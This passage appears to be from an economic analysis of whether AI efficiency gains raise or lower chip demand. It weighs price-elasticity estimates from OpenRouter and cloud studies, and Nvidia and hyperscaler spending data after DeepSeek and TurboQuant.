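Gillingham and colleagues give an example from energy research of how much this can matter. A Mexican programme paid households to replace old appliances with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% after families replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner. The new machines may have been bigger or quieter, which would have given people more reason to run them. A study that attributed the rise to cheaper cooling alone would overstate how strongly demand responds to price. Comparing token prices with token sales while the models are improving would lead to the same error.

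Companies reinvest efficiency gains most directly in training. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calls such a gain a "compute multiplier". In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A twofold multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. He says companies don't keep the other $5 million, and the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models". Spending then typically rises, because a more intelligent system is worth so much.

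Whether greater efficiency should raise chip purchases depends on how much further progress is worth. Suppose a laboratory chooses its training budget to maximise the value of the model minus the cost of computing. "Effective training" means the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency.

| Value of a better model | Best budget after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase in effective training adds the same amount of value | Unchanged |
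| Value grows with the square root of effective training | Doubles |
| Value grows only in proportion to the fall in pretraining loss (with *a* = 0.05) | Falls by 3% |

If every percentage point is worth the same, Amodei's coding figures fit the top row, since each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 points. A laboratory would then keep its budget and train a better model, using up the saving without spending more. Companies would spend more, as he claims, only if later improvements were worth more than earlier ones. He thinks they are, and suggests that another factor of 10 may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. As the head of Anthropic, Amodei is well placed to know what such companies plan to do, but he is hardly neutral on whether the spending will pay off.

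DeepSeek seems to have bought far more computing than its cheap training run needed. It put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, but Amodei cites reports that it owned about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia GPUs, worth around $1 billion, though he adds that nobody outside the company could be certain of that number. Laboratories use the extra chips to test ideas and to train models they don't release, so a cheaper final run may save only a small part of the total cost.

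Competition also discourages laboratories from using efficiency gains to spend less on chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when models compete directly, as in financial trading, a small lead can bring very large rewards.

In a simple example, two laboratories compete for a market worth $100 million, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined effective training. The best budget for each is $25 million. If a published method makes both twice as efficient, their market shares and best budgets stay the same. A laboratory that alone used the gain to halve its spending would drop from half of the market to a third, losing about $17 million of sales to save $12.5 million. Rivalry therefore keeps spending from falling, but it doesn't make spending grow unless the market grows too.

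Developers gain less from reinvesting efficiency savings once a model is nearly as good as it can usefully be. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Training such software more efficiently simply saves computing.

Earlier kinds of computing ran into limits on human attention, since people can watch only so much video. Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models have no such limit, because they can keep improving by working longer on each problem. This is a good reason to expect demand to last longer than it did for video, but users still stop paying when the next improvement in an answer is worth less than it costs. If the cost fell tenfold, they would buy more reasoning before stopping, but how much more would depend on the problem, since someone designing a drug might buy all the extra reasoning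 available and someone who wants a recipe would buy none.

### AI as a substitute for labour

Epoch AI argues that the comparison with coal is inconclusive because the size of a rebound varies so much between markets. In its view, the effect on spending depends on whether AI replaces other things that companies buy, above all human work, or is used alongside them. If AI replaces them easily, companies will shift spending towards it as it gets cheaper, but if they use it only alongside people, cheaper AI will take a smaller share of their budgets.

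Efficiency gains can increase the use of a resource by drawing users away from substitutes, as happened with coal. Jevons's *The Coal Question* reports that British textile factories had 137,711 horsepower from steam and 23,724 from water in 1856. Water wheels were already close to their maximum possible efficiency, while steam engines could still improve a great deal. Each improvement led more mills to switch from water to steam, so they burned coal for work that water had done.

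The economics is easiest to see with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative price changes. If *p* is the price of AI work and *w* the wage, then

spending on AI / spending on wages is proportional to (*p*/*w*)^(1−*σ*).

As long as AI is a tiny part of total costs, *σ* is nearly equal to the price elasticity *ε*, so the threshold is again 1 or very slightly less. In a model that Stern describes, the short-run rebound equals *σ* divided by one minus the resource's share of costs. Research on energy suggests a *σ* between 0.6 and 1, which usually keeps the rebound below 100%. With a *σ* of 1.5 and a cost share of 1%, the rebound would be 152%.

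Epoch AI put US spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP in early 2025, and wages at about 60%. It argued that AI able to do any job could eventually raise computing spending to the level of wages, a 100-fold increase. The next table shows how far AI prices would have to fall for that to happen if wages stayed constant. The last column assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms together cut the cost of AI work 4.2-fold a year.

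| *σ* | AI spending relative to wages after a tenfold price fall | Price fall needed for a 100-fold rise | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down by 68% | Never happens | Never |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times | 10,000-fold | 6.4 |
| 2 | 10 times | 100-fold | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100 times | 10-fold | 1.6 |

The answer changes greatly with *σ* and reverses when *σ* is low, so a forecaster can learn very little from the size of the wage bill alone.

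Historical data don't yield a single value for *σ* either. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this was because many markets had become saturated, since few people want a second phone.

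It also points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving. Better algorithms therefore don't necessarily reduce spending, but they may not have caused the increase, because better models and eager investors could have raised spending over the same years even without cheaper training.

Whether AI replaces workers also depends on what it can do. If a model can't run a payroll department, making it ten times cheaper won't replace the department, but using the efficiency gain to build a better model may. Anthropic's work on AMD chips is an example of AI replacing human work, because a model wrote almost all the kernels. At Infinity, AI worked alongside engineers, who still had to direct the agents.

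Philip Hanser, an economist at Northeastern University, expects AI to use up its efficiency gains if it replaces what people do, but perhaps not if it assists them. He told Northeastern Global News that he didn't know which would predominate (*What is Jevons Paradox?*, 2025).

Another problem with treating the wage bill as a target is that AI spending may fall far short of the wages it replaces. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs $6,000. Spending on computing rises by at most $6,000, and the company or its customers keep the other 90% of the old wage. For AI spending to reach the old wage bill, the company would have to buy ten times as much of this work, or the AI's price would have to stay near the wage. Competition between AI companies pushes the price down, though a severe shortage of chips could keep it high.

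Epoch AI's argument is still the most convincing explanation of how chip demand could keep growing for many years despite rising efficiency, because wages are far larger than any existing software market. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular efficiency gain, because a better cache or a smaller model raises chip purchases only if users have more work to run at the new price.

### Dividing the gain

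Even if greater efficiency increases AI use, Nvidia doesn't necessarily keep the financial gain. It can go to the company that owns or makes the chip, the AI provider that runs models on it, or the users who buy the tokens.

If a GPU produces 18 million tokens an hour and the provider sells them at $0.30 per million, the provider's revenue is $5.40 an hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the hourly cost of an owned GPU into depreciation, power and maintenance. For a provider that rents the chip, rent replaces depreciation. If the provider's other costs are $1.40 an hour, it can pay up to $4.00 an hour in rent without losing money.

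If new software doubles the output to 36 million tokens an hour, the GPU earns $10.80 at the old token price and could cover a rent of $9.40. If the token price halves, the GPU earns $5.40, as before, and can still cover only $4.00. The gain is worth $5.40 an hour however the companies and their customers divide it.

| Outcome | Token price per million | Rent per hour | Extra for chip owner | Extra for AI provider | Saving for users |
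|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner keeps it | $0.30 | $9.40 | $5.40 | $0 | $0 |
| AI provider keeps it | $0.30 | $4.00 | $0 | $5.40 | $0 |
| Users keep it | $0.15 | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | $5.40 |
| All three share it | $0.20 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $3.60 |

The example holds the other costs at $1.40 after output doubles. That is roughly realistic, because a chip that produces less costs nearly as much to own. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, a 2026 model of such costs, puts electricity at only 3.7% of the full cost of inference and calculates that about 88 cents of each extra dollar of revenue becomes gross profit.

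An AI provider that keeps a new method secret can keep the whole gain until rivals learn the method and competition lowers the token price. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so this happens sooner. In 2025, the Kent Clark Center saw such competition as the deeper worry for the big technology companies, because investors had valued them as future near-monopolies and DeepSeek's arrival suggested a much more competitive market.

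Firms that build products on someone else's model may not share in the gain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which a provider sells its AI model to companies that adapt it for their own customers. In that market, cheaper computing always raises the provider's profits and consumers' benefits, but the companies in between can lose. As their products improve and demand for the model grows, the provider may charge them more for inference.

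The rent goes first to whoever owns the chip, often a cloud company. If software doubles the output of a GPU that Nvidia sold last year, Nvidia earns nothing more from that chip, but it benefits when it sells the next one. At the extreme, a GPU that can earn an extra $5.40 every hour is worth about $47,000 more a year to its buyer. Jevons saw a similar advantage for the owners of a resource when he wrote that better steam engines would favour "those who then possess coal" over people who relied on wind or water.

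### What moves the gain towards Nvidia or its customers

If the improvement works on every chip and nobody can get more chips, the chip's owner gains when demand is elastic. At an elasticity of 1.5, the token price falls from $0.30 to $0.19, the GPU earns $6.80 an hour, and the hourly rent it can support rises from $4.00 to $5.40. At an elasticity of 0.5, the token price falls to $0.075 and the GPU can support a rent of only $1.30. In both cases, rent changes by a larger percentage than revenue because the other hourly costs stay at $1.40.

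When chips are plentiful, who keeps the gain depends on which chips can use the new software. Suppose a rival's chip has a total cost of $5.40 an hour and also produces 18 million tokens an hour. Providers can get as many of these chips as they want, and Nvidia doesn't make enough chips to serve the whole market, so the rival's cost sets the token price.

| Effect of the new software | Rival's tokens per hour | Token price per million | Rent an Nvidia GPU can bear |
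|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 million | $0.30 | $4.00 |
| Doubles Nvidia's output only | 18 million | $0.30 | $9.40 |
| Doubles Nvidia's output, raises the rival's by 80% | 32.4 million | $0.17 | $4.60 |
| Doubles both | 36 million | $0.15 | $4.00 |

A chip-specific optimisation can therefore be worth far more to Nvidia than an equally large gain that works on every chip. But if engineers port the optimisation to the rival's chip and get most of the speedup there, users receive nearly all the benefit, even if nobody stops buying from Nvidia.

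The gain to Nvidia then depends heavily on how long rivals take to port the software. If a rival needed a year, an Nvidia GPU could earn up to $47,000 extra in the meantime. If coding agents did it in three days, the advantage would be worth about $390. The actual figure would usually lie between these, because real ports also need testing and rivals may never match some kernels. Since each optimisation loses its value as others copy it, Nvidia has a strong reason to keep releasing new ones.

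When an efficiency gain works on every company's chips, lock-in lets Nvidia keep part of it. If a firm's work would cost $20 million on a rival's chips, plus $20 million to switch, Nvidia can charge up to $40 million. If a better model design then halves the computing needed, the rival's chips would cost $10 million, but switching would still cost $20 million. Nvidia could charge up to $30 million for half as many chips, or 50% more per chip. If switching cost only $2 million, Nvidia's maximum would fall from $22 million to $12 million, which is only about 9% more per chip. Nvidia can't fully exploit this, because it would need to set a separate price for every customer, and a small firm can rent GPUs from dozens of competing companies.

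Large buyers with portable software can claim a share of the gain without moving any work to other chips. OpenAI's estimated 30% discount on Nvidia chips is an example, if the estimate is right. The discount goes first to the AI provider, and reaches users only if competition makes the provider cut its prices.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it has gained mainly by selling more, with little change in its markup. Its net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, roughly double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points, so its prices rose about 6% relative to production costs. Dollar prices may have risen by more than 6% if components also became more expensive.

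Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, secwatch.observer reports. Its prices would then be 10% to 13% lower relative to its costs. The forecast alone doesn't show whether its suppliers or its customers would be keeping more of each dollar.

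## How strongly demand for AI responds to price

Greater efficiency raises chip purchases if the price elasticity of demand for AI is above 1, or above a higher threshold if sellers keep part of the gain. This elasticity measures how much total AI use responds to a general fall in AI prices. Nobody has measured it directly, because AI companies rarely change their prices together. When one company cuts its price, some of its extra sales are new use and the rest come from its rivals.

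### Switching and new demand

Suppose a small company sells 10 million of the 1,000 million tokens that people buy each day. It halves its price and its sales rise to 40 million, so its own price elasticity is 2. But if 27 million of the 30 million extra tokens are sales taken from rivals, total use has grown by only 3 million tokens, or 0.3%.

In a standard model in which users divide their spending among similar products, the elasticity that one seller observes is

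*η* = (1 − *m*) × *κ* + *m* × *ε*,

where *m* is the seller's share of spending, *κ* measures how readily users switch between products, and *ε* is the elasticity of the whole market. For a seller with 1% of the market and a *κ* of 2, *η* is 1.98 if *ε* is 0 and 2.01 if *ε* is 3. Its sales figures therefore contain almost no information about *ε*. If all sellers cut their prices by the same percentage, nobody has a reason to switch, and only *ε* matters.

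Comparing different models doesn't solve the problem, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But people used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.4 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it cost about 13 times as much per token. They chose it for its quality and presumably would have used it more at a lower price.

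Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that OpenRouter's daily volume grew from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. Yet the average price developers paid for input tokens stayed near $1 per million that year. Developers were moving to better models at similar prices, and new developers were joining, so the growth is weak evidence of how developers respond to price.

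### Comparing hosts of the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful estimate of how demand for AI responds to price. It compares companies that host the same open model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host sells more than another.

The study used 32,539 observations of hosts' prices and daily tokens from OpenRouter. It estimated how the logarithm of tokens varied with the logarithm of price, after allowing for speed, delay and the length of text each host accepted.

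| What the comparison holds constant | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on that date, and each host's usual popularity for that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it mixes good and bad models. The second compares hosts of the same model, but a cheap host might also be more reliable. Demirer and colleagues prefer the third, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between hosts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this elasticity may not be above 1.

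The third estimate is also closer to *κ* than to *ε*. It compares hosts on the same day, so if every host halved its price at once and use of the model doubled, the calculation would attribute the increase to other changes in demand for the model that day, not to the price cut. Developers can change hosts more easily than they can find new uses for AI, so *ε* should be lower than 1.11. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run. Their figures support this conclusion but don't show how far below 1.11 *ε* lies.

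The estimate may overstate how much attention developers pay to price, because OpenRouter's software often chooses the host itself, partly by price. Busy hosts may also raise their prices, which would make demand look less responsive than it is. The method works only for open models, because hosts of closed models rarely compete on price.

Demirer and colleagues also had records of how individual firms used models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from July 2023 to June 2025. They used these records to study how firms choose models, not to estimate an elasticity. In a typical month, over half of the firms used only one model, and most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their work.

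Their studies of new models come closer to separating switching from new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. On Azure, the share of firms using older models dropped steeply after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, both fast and cheap, grew quickly without a visible drop in use of other leading models. Some coding apps offered Grok free. The growth of these two models is the study's best evidence that low prices create new use, although some of the users may have switched from services outside OpenRouter.

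### Slower responses to lower prices

A firm may switch to a cheaper host within a day of a price cut, but building a product that was previously too expensive to run can take a year. If the long-run elasticity is 2 but users have made only 30% of the adjustment when researchers stop measuring, the researchers will find an elasticity of about 0.6 and wrongly conclude that efficiency reduces chip demand.

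Demirer and colleagues accept that a Jevons effect could appear over longer periods. They note that the huge growth in tokens is consistent with one, though better models could also explain that growth.

### A model of how developers choose

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) also covered closed models, using weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value classes. The average prices of the resulting 20 products did change over time, partly because developers switched between models in the same class.

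Lisk used a nested logit, a model of choice in which products in the same group are closer substitutes than products in different groups. The groups were open and closed AI models. Sellers can charge more for popular products, which would bias a simple comparison of price and demand, so Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products.

The average product had a price elasticity of 0.78. When a product's price rose 1%, use of another product in the same group rose by an average of 0.126%, compared with 0.008% for a product in the other group. Developers who leave a closed model mostly switch to another closed one.

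A nested logit also needs an "outside option", the use that developers could have bought on OpenRouter but didn't. Nobody can observe it, so Lisk assumed that the potential market was twice the actual one. The elasticity rises to 1.10 if the multiple is 1.5 and to 1.21 if it is 2.5. With a multiple of 3, the model no longer works and higher prices appear to raise demand.

Lisk's coefficients also imply an *ε* of about 0.1. In this kind of model, *ε* equals the price coefficient (0.211) multiplied by the outside option's share of the potential market (0.5). At that value, total use would grow by only about 7% if every seller halved its price. The estimate deserves little weight because Lisk's calculation removes anything that affects all products in the same week, so the figure comes from the assumed form of the model and an assumed market size.

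### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A much larger price change came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, developers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts to 60% and 90%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributes the list-price cuts to years of improvements in how it builds and serves models, so OpenAI was passing on an efficiency gain to its customers.

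OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discounts with use from 8 to 26 July.

| Model | Price during most of the programme | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 40% of launch price | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 10% of launch price | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | Unchanged | 1.11 times | None |

The elasticity for Terra is ln 5.6 ÷ ln (1 ÷ 0.4), or 1.72 ÷ 0.92, which is about 1.9. If Terra would have grown 11% anyway, as Sol did, its elasticity falls to 1.8.

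These figures overstate how much the whole market would respond. Terra and Luna together had only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the discounts, so the formula for *η* gives almost all the weight to switching. Terra was also less than three weeks old, and developers were still trying it out. The extra 50% discount applied only through OpenRouter, so customers who bought directly from OpenAI could have moved their existing work to OpenRouter. Others may have hurried to run large jobs before the offer ended.

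Terra and Luna's share rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. OpenRouter concludes that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI, because competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. But models can lose share without losing tokens. If two models in a market of 1,000 tokens grow from 7 tokens to 84 while all the others stay the same, their share also rises from 0.7% to 7.8%, even though nobody has switched models.

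OpenRouter's other figures allow a rough test of whether the discounts created new use or drew it from other models. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share grew from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total volume must have grown by about 10%. For every 1,000 tokens used across all models before the discounts, Terra and Luna gained about 79 and the other models together gained about 21, which increased the other models' volume by 2%. If the other models would have grown 2% without the discounts, all of Terra and Luna's extra tokens were new use, but if they would have grown 10%, nearly all came from switching.

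The second case looks more likely. Sol grew 11%, even though it may have lost some users to cheaper models in the same family. In Lisk's data from the previous winter, OpenRouter's volume tripled in six months, a rate that would give about 12% growth over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. Still, an error of a few percentage points in the expected growth would completely change the answer.

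More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the programme. In the six days after it ended, 32% of them used the models again, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Total use of the two models averaged 1.38 times its level during the discounts. If OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force, the price had just doubled, so a simple calculation would show demand rising with price. In a later post, OpenRouter attributed the rise mostly to a few very large users. Changes in those users' plans could also have distorted the 5.6-fold increase.

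### Evidence from cloud computing and the price of closed models

Ordinary cloud computing has a longer history of price changes. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya found in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* that demand for public cloud services was modestly elastic, while demand for buying or renting servers was extremely inelastic. Hull and Sattath give the cloud estimate as 1.2, for Amazon's service in 2013. Many firms were then moving from their own servers to the cloud, so some of that response was probably also switching.

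Newer studies of cloud computing found lower elasticities. Hull and Sattath cite a 2026 paper by Jin, Peng and Wang with averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, the units in which cloud companies rent out computers. Brand and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 in a 2025 paper. Demand for AI could be more elastic, since firms are still finding new uses for it.

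Many AI customers also seem willing to pay far more than they have to. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at about six times the average price of open ones. Open models typically matched the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months. Nagle and Yue calculate that average prices would fall by over 70% if users replaced closed models with open ones that were cheaper and better on benchmarks.

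They suggest several possible reasons why users don't switch, including the cost of changing software, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models. Benchmarks may also miss differences that users notice. The six-fold premium is strong evidence that developers often put other factors ahead of price when choosing a model. It is much weaker evidence about *ε*, because a developer who insists on Claude might still give it twice as much work if its price halved.

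### The estimates side by side

The last row of the table is there only for comparison. Its values, from *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, are assumptions based on research into internet services and Bitcoin adoption.

| Source | What was priced | Population | Period | Elasticity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One host's version of an open model | OpenRouter users | 2025 | 1.11 | Measures switching between hosts |
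| Lisk | One company's models in one class | OpenRouter users | August 2025 to February 2026 | 0.78; 1.10 or 1.21 with other market sizes | Assumes the size of the potential market |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | OpenRouter users | November 2024 to November 2025 | 0.05 to 0.07 | Better models cost more |
| OpenRouter | Terra and Luna | OpenRouter users | July to August 2026 | 1.9 and 1.1 | New models with a tiny market share |
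| Jiang and colleagues | Amazon's cloud service | Early cloud customers | 2013 | 1.2 | Not AI; probably includes switching |
| Jin, Peng and Wang | Groups of virtual machines | Cloud customers | Published 2026 | 0.63 to 0.94 | Not AI |
| Brand and colleagues | Virtual machines | Cloud customers | Published 2025 | About 0.5 | Not AI |
| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | AI computing in an energy model | United States | To 2050 | 0.2 to 0.7 | Assumed |

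All four sets of AI estimates come from OpenRouter data. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the inference market. Programming accounts for about half of its recent use. The data also leave out people with chatbot subscriptions, who pay the same monthly fee however many questions they ask within their limits. Cheaper computing may give them higher limits or better models without changing that fee.

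Estimates of how strongly demand responds to price vary so widely that, under the demand rule, efficiency gains could either raise or lower chip purchases. The next table assumes that a threefold efficiency gain reaches users in full. The last column also assumes that the cost of computing falls 1.4-fold a year, and shows how much demand would have to grow from other causes, such as better models, to match the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in new capacity.

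| Market elasticity | Chip demand after a threefold efficiency gain | Growth needed from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 times | 6.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.58 times | 3.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.80 times | 2.4-fold |
| 1.1 | 1.12 times | 1.5-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.69 times | Halves |

An elasticity of 1.9 would mean that demand from all other causes halved while models improved rapidly. That is hard to believe, although a shortage of chips could have kept sales below demand. In the short run, the market's elasticity is probably below 1.1, so a sudden efficiency gain would more likely reduce the need for chips than increase it. Over several years the elasticity could well be above 1, but none of these studies lasted long enough to test that.

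### Data that would narrow the range

OpenRouter could use its existing records to check whether customers who took up the discounts increased their total use of all models more than similar customers who didn't. This would distinguish new use from switching between models on OpenRouter, but not from use that customers moved from other providers.

A large AI company or cloud provider could run a better test by giving a random half of its customers a discount on every model for a year or more. The other half would show how much use was growing anyway. Discounting every model would give customers no new reason to switch between them, and the long period would give them time to build new products. The researchers would still need to see customers' bills from other providers, because customers move work to a company that offers a discount.

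They would need to count chip time as well as tokens, because some customers would switch to models that need less computing per token.

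## Chip purchases and rents since January 2025

Two efficiency advances since the start of 2025 set off falls in chipmakers' shares: DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which seemed to need very few GPUs, and Google's TurboQuant, which reduces the memory a running model uses. The data on chip sales and rents that followed cover almost two years, far longer than any study of AI prices, but they reflect everything else that happened in the industry as well as the efficiency gains.

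### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, the whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, the slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 57 days of continuous use, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on most tests. R1, released on 20 January 2025, added reinforcement learning to V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of that stage at $294,000.

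The $5.6 million left out earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek's report acknowledged. It also left out staff costs and the price of the chips. If DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, as the reports cited by Amodei suggested, the final run used about 4% of them.

Part of the saving came from working around the H800's slower NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which Nvidia had cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 to comply with US export rules. Each token in V3 goes to several experts, often on different machines, and the chips would otherwise have spent about as long passing data as calculating. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that the chips processed one batch while transferring data for another. It also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors for communication and wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's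 intermediate language, to reduce interference with the calculations. That code works only on Nvidia's chips, although the mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic on any maker's.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered. Investors feared that AI companies had ordered far too many chips.

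Chip orders held up after the share-price fall. Within two weeks, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 totals. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the fall and $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later. That was a rise of 75%, slower than the 93% growth of the year before.

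### Google's TurboQuant

TurboQuant compresses the key-value cache, the stored record of a conversation. It first rotates each row of numbers at random, which spreads any unusually large value over the whole row so that it doesn't spoil the rounding of its neighbours. For example, turning the pair (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1). The rotated numbers all follow nearly the same known distribution, so one fixed table of rounding levels suits every row and the software needn't store a scale for each block. A second step can use one more bit per number to correct the bias that rounding introduces into attention scores.

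In the Google researchers' tests, 3.5 bits per number gave the same quality as 16 bits, and 2.5 bits was slightly worse. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B needs 33 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 7 at 3.5 bits.

Google publicised the method in late March 2026 and said it cut cache memory at least sixfold. Over the next few days, shares in the Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell by about 5% or 6%, and shares in their American rival Micron also fell. Investors feared that data centres would need less memory. Yet the research paper had been public since April 2025, and an operator that already stored its cache in 8 bits would shrink it only 2.3-fold.

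Operators can also fill the memory that compression frees with more conversations. Suppose a GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights take up 70. The remaining 122 gigabytes can hold three of these long conversations without compression and 17 with it. An operator with enough customers waiting would serve more of them rather than use less memory.

Memory has become more expensive since memory shares fell, though less than a year has passed. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) cites reports that contract prices for HBM3E, the high-bandwidth memory in Blackwell chips, rose 20% by late June and that prices for its successor, HBM4, would double in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 43% between the April and October quarters. Compression therefore did not produce a glut of memory. It may have kept prices lower than they would have been, but it is unclear how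 many operators use TurboQuant.

### Nvidia's sales and the cloud companies' spending

Nvidia's quarterly results show growth slowing for two quarters after DeepSeek's release and then accelerating for a year.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | 93% |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 73% |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 56% |
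| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 66% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 75% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 92% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 117% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 110% |

The quarter to July 2025 was the weakest because the new licence requirement, rather than any gain in efficiency, cut sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, by about $4 billion from the previous quarter. By August 2026 Nvidia's forecasts included no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, so buyers elsewhere accounted for the growth.

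S&P Global (2026) reports that sales to the largest cloud companies rose 102% to $48.7 billion in the July quarter, while sales to smaller clouds, industry and other firms rose 138% to $40.3 billion.

Capital spending by the four largest American buyers has accelerated in the same way. This spending includes buildings, power equipment and the companies' own chips as well as Nvidia's.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
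|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion |
| Total | $251 billion | $412 billion |

The investment site Parameter put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $700 billion, which would be another 70% rise. Amazon's plan had reached $220 billion by the end of July, according to Tunguz.

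Sales figures are a weak test of demand because, for much of this period, Nvidia sold everything it could make. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year that starts in February 2027 and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". If customers want 130 chips, Nvidia can make 100, and an efficiency gain cuts demand to 110, Nvidia still sells 100. The fall in demand shortens the queue but doesn't show up in revenue.

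### Token volumes and prices

Google has published the longest series of token counts. Its products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 1,300 trillion by October 2025, a 134-fold increase in 18 months. Microsoft reported processing 100 trillion tokens in the first three months of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about 2.3-fold while Google's token count grew 134-fold. The comparison is imperfect because Google mostly uses its own TPUs and many of its tokens come from small models that write summaries for search results. Even so, the gap shows that token counts are a poor guide to chip purchases when each chip produces far more tokens than before.

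Recent spending figures give less support for a large rebound. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39% from October to November 2026 and that spending rose 8%. Taken alone, these changes imply a price elasticity of about 1.2. But spending had grown 40% in October, and if token use would have grown as much in November without a price cut, the elasticity drops to 0.5. The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, which usually need less chip time per token.

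In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, says that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could now do much of their work. Phillips accepts that lower prices have increased use, as Jevons would have expected, but argues that investors care about dollars. Chip-hours are what matter to chipmakers, and chip rents are the closest thing to a direct measure of how scarce they are.

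### H100 rents from 2023 to spring 2026

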